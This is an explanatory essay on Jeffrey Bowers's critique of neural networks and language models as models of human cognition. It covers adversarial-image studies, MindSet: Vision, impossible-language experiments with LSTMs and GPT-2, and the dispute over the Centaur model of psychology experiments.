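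Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that this figure greatly overstated the agreement. It counted participants as agreeing with the network if they chose its label for at least two of the 48 images, along with half of those who chose it for exactly one. Someone guessing at random has about a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing (26% plus half of 37%). On average, participants chose the network's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants chose it for half of the images.

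Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In the first, people chose between four labels for each of ten images. One image contained a bright orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. When the wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also fitted what was visible ("lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve), agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People seem to have used colours and curves to rule out labels, without recognising the object.

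In the second experiment, people agreed with the network well above chance on some images and below chance on others, though the same method had generated both sets for the same categories. If people and the network had similar visual representations of penguins, agreement should have varied much less from one penguin image to another.

However, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that slight changes to ordinary photographs, designed to mislead networks, also influence people's judgements. Their images were still recognisable photographs, whereas Dujmović and colleagues mostly tested patterns that showed no recognisable object. The two findings are compatible, but they rule out the claim that images that fool a network never affect people.

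### The commentators' objections

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published *Deep problems* in 2023 with replies from other researchers. Many argued that a model of vision must at least be able to process real images. James DiCarlo and colleagues, several of whom work on Brain-Score, wrote that Bowers's group had criticised DNNs without offering a better alternative. Bradley Love and Robert Mok accused the group of preferring toy models that fit a checklist of laboratory findings. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that DNNs are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of one network does not refute the approach. Felix Wichmann and colleagues saw no evidence that future networks could not overcome at least some of the failures. Several commentators also took Bowers to be recommending that psychologists abandon DNNs.

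Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny this last charge in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, and the text of *Deep problems* supports them. It lists four ways forward. The first is to keep working with standard DNNs but change their design and training to fit psychological findings. The others are to build networks around those findings from the start, to work on abilities that current DNNs lack, and to evolve networks by computer.

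Bowers and colleagues reply that recognising photographs is "a perk, not a barrier to entry", and that a model must explain important findings to be taken seriously. They point to JIM, a model that Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992. Unlike standard DNNs, JIM can't recognise photographs, only simple line drawings. But it accounts for people's sensitivity to the relations between parts, which standard DNNs do not. DiCarlo and colleagues are therefore wrong that Bowers's group named no alternatives. Still, nobody has shown that JIM's mechanism would work on a photograph of a crowded street, which human vision can handle.

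In a later online exchange, a defender of large networks argued that Bowers's objection to benchmarks also applies to experiments. If many mechanisms can produce the same benchmark score, many can also produce the same result in a narrow laboratory task, including some that would never work in the real world. Bowers agreed that success on a set of experiments guarantees nothing and more testing is always necessary, but maintained that experiments are still the only way to find out whether a network does something as people do. He also mentioned reports that language models can predict activity in the visual cortex of macaques, and asked whether anyone thinks this explains how V1 works.

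The dispute is narrower than the tone of the commentaries suggests. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) call DNNs promising but "not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects. They also warn against ranking models on a single scale, because a model can predict well without explaining much. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge some successes. They were surprised that DNNs trained on photographs are sensitive to many of the shape features that Biederman thought important for human recognition, and they replicated the result. In 2023 Don Yin, Biscione and Bowers reported that networks trained to identify written words account well for form priming, in which briefly seeing a similar string of letters affects how fast people recognise a word. Bowers considers this better evidence than a benchmark score, because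 the networks had to match the effects of specific changes to the letters.

### Severe testing and peer review

Bowers takes his standard for good evidence, the severe test, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test would probably show a claim to be false if it were false. Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, applies a weak version of this standard to his work: data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had almost no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. RSA fails even this weak version in Dujmović's simulation, because a network that classified objects by patches of pixels scored about as well as an ordinary one. The line figures are a more severe test, because a network that ignored relations would probably fail.

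Bowers thinks severe tests are rare partly because of peer review. He says reviewers and editors tell his group that showing a network to be unlike people is not enough, and that a paper needs a "solution", meaning a network that is more like people. Mayo suggests calling findings that a network is unlike people "falsifying" rather than "negative". A null result usually means only that a study failed to detect an effect, whereas these experiments contradict a specific claim.

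In a comment under Mayo's post, Bowers reported that the machine learning conference NeurIPS had twice rejected his group's set of vision tests, MindSet: Vision, and that another conference, ICLR, had rejected it once. One reviewer objected that it was unclear how the results would help improve the networks. Bowers did see a little progress, such as a Brain-Score competition that invited researchers to design tests that models would fail.

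The reviewers' comments show that some of them hold this attitude, but Bowers's examples come largely from a debate he is part of and cannot show how common it is. A fair test would compare acceptance rates for papers that report similarities with those for equally good papers that report differences. His group has also published many of its critical results in good journals, including *eLife* and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The reviewer's objection makes more sense at an engineering conference than in psychology, where learning that a model is wrong is useful in itself.

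### MindSet: Vision and newer networks

MindSet: Vision is the group's alternative to a single benchmark score. Biscione and colleagues provide images for 30 psychological experiments, with code for changing the images and testing networks on them. In the March 2026 version, they tested 15 networks on nine of the experiments. The networks included newer designs than those in the 2020 studies, and two had the highest scores on Brain-Score at the time.

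The results were mixed. Like people, the networks treated a partly hidden shape as if it continued behind the object in front. Most also showed the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical arcs looks longer, although some estimated its length at ten times the true value. The networks consistently failed to show the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. They were also less sensitive than people to relations between parts. People recognise more than 90% of the altered drawings, and no network's accuracy was close to that. The researchers reported the layer with the largest effect for each network, which makes the successes less impressive than they look. They call their analyses superficial and expect that researchers can build DNNs that pass many of the tests.

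An independent group has since used MindSet to test commercial systems that answer questions about images. For *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), Gene Tangtartharakul, Katherine Storrs and their colleagues gave 51 tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024. They took 22 of the tests from MindSet and the rest from sets that clinicians and researchers use to assess people's vision. Storrs's involvement gives the study added credibility, since *Deep problems* quotes a 2021 paper of hers as an example of the claim that DNNs are the best current models of high-level vision.

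The systems slightly outperformed people at recognising objects, but did much worse at comparing the lengths of lines, matching unfamiliar shapes and separating overlapping ones. GPT-4o and Claude scored more than two standard deviations below the human average on 18 of 50 tests, and Gemini on 16. A doctor would treat a score that low in a patient as a sign of impairment. In *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), the University of Auckland's announcement of the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Storrs says this combination of strengths and weaknesses is extremely rare in people.

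This supports Bowers's view that a system can recognise objects very well without seeing as people do. The fault may not lie in the systems' vision, though, because they had to answer in words, and other researchers have found that the language part of such a system can fail to use the necessary information even when the visual part contains it. All three systems also date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of how the newest systems would do.

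## Language models and simulated participants

Bowers makes the same argument about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text. They can write good sentences without having learned language as people do. In his 2023 interview on Brain Inspired, he compared ChatGPT with DALL-E, a program that makes pictures. He argued that nobody would call DALL-E the best theory of human painting, even if one of its pictures won a competition. He also found it implausible that a small child's main aim is to predict the next word, rather than to get a cookie or have someone agree that an animal is a doggy.

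Language models also predict brain activity, but Bowers trusts this evidence even less than the equivalent evidence for vision models. One paper had reported that a model accounted for 100% of the explainable variation in people's brain responses to language. "Explainable" variation is the part that can be predicted from other people's brain activity, which Bowers put at about 10% of the total. He added that the model sometimes predicted activity outside the language system just as well. The interviewer suggested that the brain may process language more widely than researchers thought, but it could also be that the predictions don't depend on the model and the brain processing language in the same way.

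### Impossible languages

In 2020 Bowers and Jeff Mitchell ran a controlled experiment based on an argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Children learn grammar from fairly little speech, which Chomsky explains by an innate "universal grammar" that makes some kinds of language easy to learn and rules out others. In machine learning terms, this is an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. A learner with this bias should learn English more easily than an impossible language, an artificial one whose rules are unlike those of any known human language. For example, an impossible language might mark negation by adding a word after the third word of a sentence. No known language does this, because human grammars depend on how words group into phrases.

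In *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020), Mitchell and Bowers trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They used about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and three altered versions of that text. To make each altered version, they put a marker at a random point in the sentence and changed what came after it.

They then tested number agreement by giving the network the beginning of a sentence and checking whether it rated the right form of the verb ("the dog barks") as more likely than the wrong one ("the dog bark"). The marker came just before the verb, so the network had to connect subject and verb across the break.

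| Training text | Change after the marker | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | 79.3% |
| Reversed | The remaining words run backwards, so "barks likes apples" becomes "apples likes barks" | 79.3% |
| Repeated | One random word appears 23 times before the sentence resumes | 73.2% |
| Shuffled | A fixed random list replaces each word with another, so "barks likes apples" becomes "and copy Simpson" | 75.6% |

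The repeated version was especially unnatural. In the test, the repeated word was the wrong form of the verb, so the network had to count 23 instances of "bark" and then expect "barks". Bowers said on Brain Inspired that this is beyond human short-term memory.

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network has no bias towards the grammars of human languages. The reversed text is their best evidence, because the network was as accurate on it as on English. The repeated text is weaker evidence, because its average comes from only a few training runs. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of six points. Mitchell and Bowers also measured accuracy only at the end of training, so the network may have learned English faster than the altered text.

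In March 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull cited Mitchell and Bowers's experiment in a *New York Times* essay, "The False Promise of ChatGPT", as evidence that such programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". This mattered to them because a program that can learn any language equally well cannot explain why human languages are the way they are. But Mitchell and Bowers had tested one point of grammar in an LSTM, whereas ChatGPT uses a newer design, the transformer. Bowers was more cautious than Chomsky. He told Brain Inspired that the results support the idea that people have inductive biases for language, but not any particular theory of Chomsky's.

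### The dispute over Kallini and colleagues

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this was the only experiment that Chomsky and others had cited for their claim. To test the claim, they trained copies of a transformer, the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, on English text and on altered versions of that text, and measured each copy's perplexity throughout training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower number means better prediction.

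Perplexity was highest when the researchers shuffled each sentence into a different random order, and next highest when they used one fixed random order for all sentences of the same length. Shuffling words only within small groups raised perplexity less, and unaltered English had the lowest perplexity of this set throughout training. The perplexity of partly and fully reversed text was much closer to that of its English-like control. The researchers also moved the marker for a singular or plural verb from directly after the verb to four words later, a rule that requires counting. They called the resulting differences in perplexity "quite minimal". A closer test showed that GPT-2 learned to expect the marker four words later, but less well than directly after the verb.

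Kallini and colleagues think GPT-2 is biased towards information locality, which means that words that help predict each other tend to be close together. Human languages have this property, and shuffling destroys it.

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who co-wrote the paper, used the result in a longer defence of language models, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argue that language models have inductive biases that match human language. They listed Mitchell and Bowers's 2020 paper among the supporting evidence, although that paper had reported no significant difference between English and the impossible languages.

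In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, a commentary on the article, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) objected that language models often learn impossible languages about as easily as real ones. They argued that the two alterations GPT-2 had the most trouble learning are poor tests. Sentences in random order have no word order to learn, and a different fixed order for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorems, by which a learning algorithm that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so every network will have trouble with some languages. But they argued that a network that easily learns a language people cannot learn is not an adequate model of human language learning.

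Futrell and Mahowald replied that Bowers and Mitchell had misdescribed the 2024 paper, which found every altered language harder than English. They also said that the paper had used linguistic biases to explain its results, so it had not concluded that learners need none.

The paper supports Futrell and Mahowald on both points, but it also supports Bowers and Mitchell's claim that GPT-2 learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English. Bowers and Mitchell are also right about the random shuffle. Even a perfect learner would have higher perplexity on it than on English, because the next word is less predictable. But a perfect learner could work out the rule behind a fixed shuffle, undo it, and predict the text as well as English. GPT-2's difficulty with the fixed shuffles is therefore evidence of a real bias, though perhaps only one towards simple, local patterns.

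Bowers and Mitchell review four later studies, and their account suggests that the type of alteration matters a great deal:

- Yang and colleagues (2025) found that language models learned several impossible languages easily but had trouble with the fixed shuffles.
- Ziv and colleagues (2025) found that models learn partly reversed text well, as in the 2020 experiment.
- Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) found that models do as well on scientific text written backwards as on ordinary text. Bradley Love had earlier defended DNNs against Bowers's critique of vision models.
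- Xu and colleagues (2025) tested languages that are implausible rather than impossible. Models had trouble with some, but the researchers warned that errors in the altered text might be the reason.

Information locality would explain why reversed sentences are easy to learn and shuffled ones are hard, because reversed words keep their neighbours. This explanation fits Kallini and colleagues' account, but a bias towards information locality is much weaker than universal grammar, since it allows half of a sentence to run backwards.

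The remaining disagreement is over what a model must do to be useful. Futrell and Mahowald say a model can teach linguists about language without being limited to human languages. They would rather study which languages are hard for models to learn and use the pattern to infer which biases help. They also doubt that people are limited in this way. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, German speakers learned invented rules mixed into Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian rules.

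Mitchell and Bowers had cited the same experiment for a different result. Its participants responded faster when using the real rules, and activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, increased only as they learned real rules. Bowers thinks adults can learn some impossible rules slowly, as a kind of problem-solving. In a 1993 study by Smith and colleagues, a man with an exceptional gift for languages learned the natural parts of an invented language but not the unnatural ones. The comparison group eventually learned some of the unnatural rules, but nobody learned to mark emphasis on the third word of a sentence. These studies suggest that people learn natural and unnatural rules differently, but they tested second languages. Nobody has tested this with a first language, because raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical.

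### Comparing networks with children

In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2025 article in *Psychological Review*, Bowers turned to how children learn a first language. Researchers had trained a network on video from a camera on one child's head, and it learned to match words with objects. Other networks had mastered grammar from about as much language as a child encounters in a few years. Many researchers took these results as evidence that children need no innate knowledge of language.

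Bowers replied that the comparisons are unfair. In a comment under *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, he wrote that he had reviewed a dozen or more such studies and that none had tested its claim severely. Some gave the networks orders of magnitude more data than a child gets, and others gave them easier tasks or information that children do not have. Some of the networks could hold hundreds or thousands of words in short-term memory.

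The gap in data between the networks and children depends partly on how one counts a child's experience. If every word spoken near a child counts, some networks get no more than children do. Bowers said on Brain Inspired that most of those words should not count, because children seem to learn little from speech they overhear, such as a foreign language on television. He was citing research from memory and said he was only 90% sure of it. Even if he is right, the objection about data does not apply to networks trained on child-sized amounts of text, so his case against those networks depends on the other differences.

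The article also reviews three sets of findings that Bowers takes as evidence that networks lack human biases. These include the work on impossible languages and the finding that children who hear only a degraded language can create a new, well-structured one, whereas networks do not. The finding about children is strong evidence that they contribute something of their own, because the structure was not in what they heard, but it does not show that the contribution is specific to language. Children also use language to communicate with other people, which is not part of a network's usual training.

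The last findings concern the critical period, the years of childhood after which people find it much harder to learn a new language. People who stop hearing their first language after this period usually keep it, but younger children can lose it. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* tested whether language models show the same effects. Ordinary training did not produce them. The researchers could reproduce them only by making the network's connections harder to change partway through training, as happens in a maturing brain. Bowers counts this as a case where adding an innate constraint made a network more like people. But becoming less flexible with age does not give a brain any knowledge of grammar, so the result is better evidence for innate limits on learning than for innate knowledge of language.

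The opposing view relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* calls a possibility proof. A language model starts training with no information about language, but afterwards it behaves in important ways like a competent adult speaker, so learning those abilities does not require innate biases specific to language. Models trained on about as much text as a person encounters strengthen the argument because they also learn robust rules of grammar, although not yet in a way that is plausible for a child.

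This is a good reply to anyone who claims that grammar cannot be learned from data alone. It does not show that children learn that way, and Futrell and Mahowald do not claim it does. They accept that children may have innate biases, but think these could be many weak preferences, some useful for more than language, rather than a fixed set of grammatical options. Bowers's evidence does not rule this out.

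McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to build biases of this kind into networks so that they would learn language quickly. Bowers argued in a comment on the paper that the added biases do not greatly reduce the amount of data the networks need. Thomas Griffiths had also led the 2012 reply to Bowers's critique of Bayesian models.

### Centaur

In July 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published a language model called Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of written records from 160 psychology experiments. According to the paper's abstract, the collection covers more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Each record describes what a participant saw and did, for example in a game about choosing magic carpets and lamps to win coins, and Centaur has to predict each choice. It predicted the choices of people left out of its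 training better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of the 160 experiments.

Bowers, Guillermo Puebla and three colleagues tested how Centaur responds to changes in a task. In a digit span test, people can repeat about seven digits from memory, but Centaur could often recall 256 correctly. In a serial reaction time task, people respond to each signal as fast as they can. Centaur responded accurately in one millisecond, far faster than any person, or in whatever time the researchers asked for.

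A model can fail these tests and still score well on Psych-101. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Binz and colleagues evaluated Centaur on digit lists of a certain length, where it predicted people's answers better than specialised models did. Good predictions at that length do not show that Centaur has a human memory limit.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues praise Psych-101 as a valuable resource but object that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely and that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thinking. They add that even a model that passed severe tests would not explain the behaviour it predicts. The University of Bristol quotes Bowers's verdict, "absurd", in the headline of its announcement of the criticism.

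*Nature* declined to publish the criticism of Centaur or its developers' reply. In his comment on severe testing, Bowers quoted the editor as saying that the developers had conceded that their model was not a theory, and that nobody should expect it to match people under extreme conditions. Bowers answered that it is not extreme to expect a model of human short-term memory to have a limited memory. *eLife* also rejected the paper, partly because the criticism depended on one result that different training might change. Bowers accepted that another model might pass the test, but said that the one published in *Nature* does not.

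Bowers has the better argument about extreme situations. The abstract of the *Nature* paper describes Centaur as able to predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". A test with 256 digits can be described in one sentence, so the claim covers it. Recalling more digits than people can is also a basic failure for a simulated participant, since such experiments are partly meant to measure memory limits.

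The developers' answer is stronger on explanation. In *AI that thinks like us*, also from the NOMIS Foundation, they present Centaur as a way to find where existing theories fall short. In the *Nature* paper, for example, Binz and colleagues looked for choices in one task that Centaur predicted and a simpler model missed, and used them to improve the simpler model. The improved version suggested that people in that task combine several rules of thumb rather than weighing all the information. Here the simpler model provides the explanation and Centaur only has to predict well on that task, so its memory for 256 digits does not matter for this purpose.

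Musslick (2025) likewise accepts that a simulator need not explain anything. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But a simulator must reproduce the effects that experiments find in people, including in new experiments. Musslick concludes that Centaur is not yet reliable enough to stand in for human participants.

According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, a study in the January 2026 issue of *National Science Open* also questioned whether Centaur uses the meaning of its instructions. According to Neuroscience News, when the researchers told Centaur to "Choose Option A", it kept picking the answers that had been correct in the original tasks. They concluded that it had learned patterns of answers. Bowers's group found almost the opposite, since Centaur followed an absurd instruction about reaction times in their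 test. The tasks were different, so both results can be true, and Centaur did not respond as a person would in either case.

### Whether AI needs to resemble minds

Bowers's claim is about how closely these systems resemble people, not about how capable they are. On Brain Inspired he called ChatGPT "bloody impressive" and admitted he had not seen it coming. He said his critique does not apply to engineers, who can reach the same goal in several ways. He would happily use a car that could drive him home safely after training on trillions of miles of simulated driving, but he would not conclude that people learn to drive that way.

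He took a similar view of general intelligence. He had no definition of it, but suggested that a practical standard might be whether a system helps people in daily life and does what they want. Such a system could consist of many separate skills, each learned from an enormous amount of data.

Shortcuts can still matter to engineers. A network that detects cancer in medical images might rely on a hospital's logo and then fail at a hospital with a different one. But if the network relies on a by-product of cancer that doctors had not noticed, Bowers sees no problem as long as the diagnoses are right.

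Bowers doubts that larger networks and more training data will produce good models of the brain. The units in a typical network differ only in their connections, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, which differ in shape, how fast they carry signals and how long they combine incoming information. Neurons also communicate in spikes, brief electrical pulses whose timing can matter. Evolution could change all of these features, but training a network changes only the strengths of its connections. Bowers called it "a big gamble" to assume that the other features can be ignored, though he allowed that the assumption might prove true for psychology and that experiments would have to settle the question.
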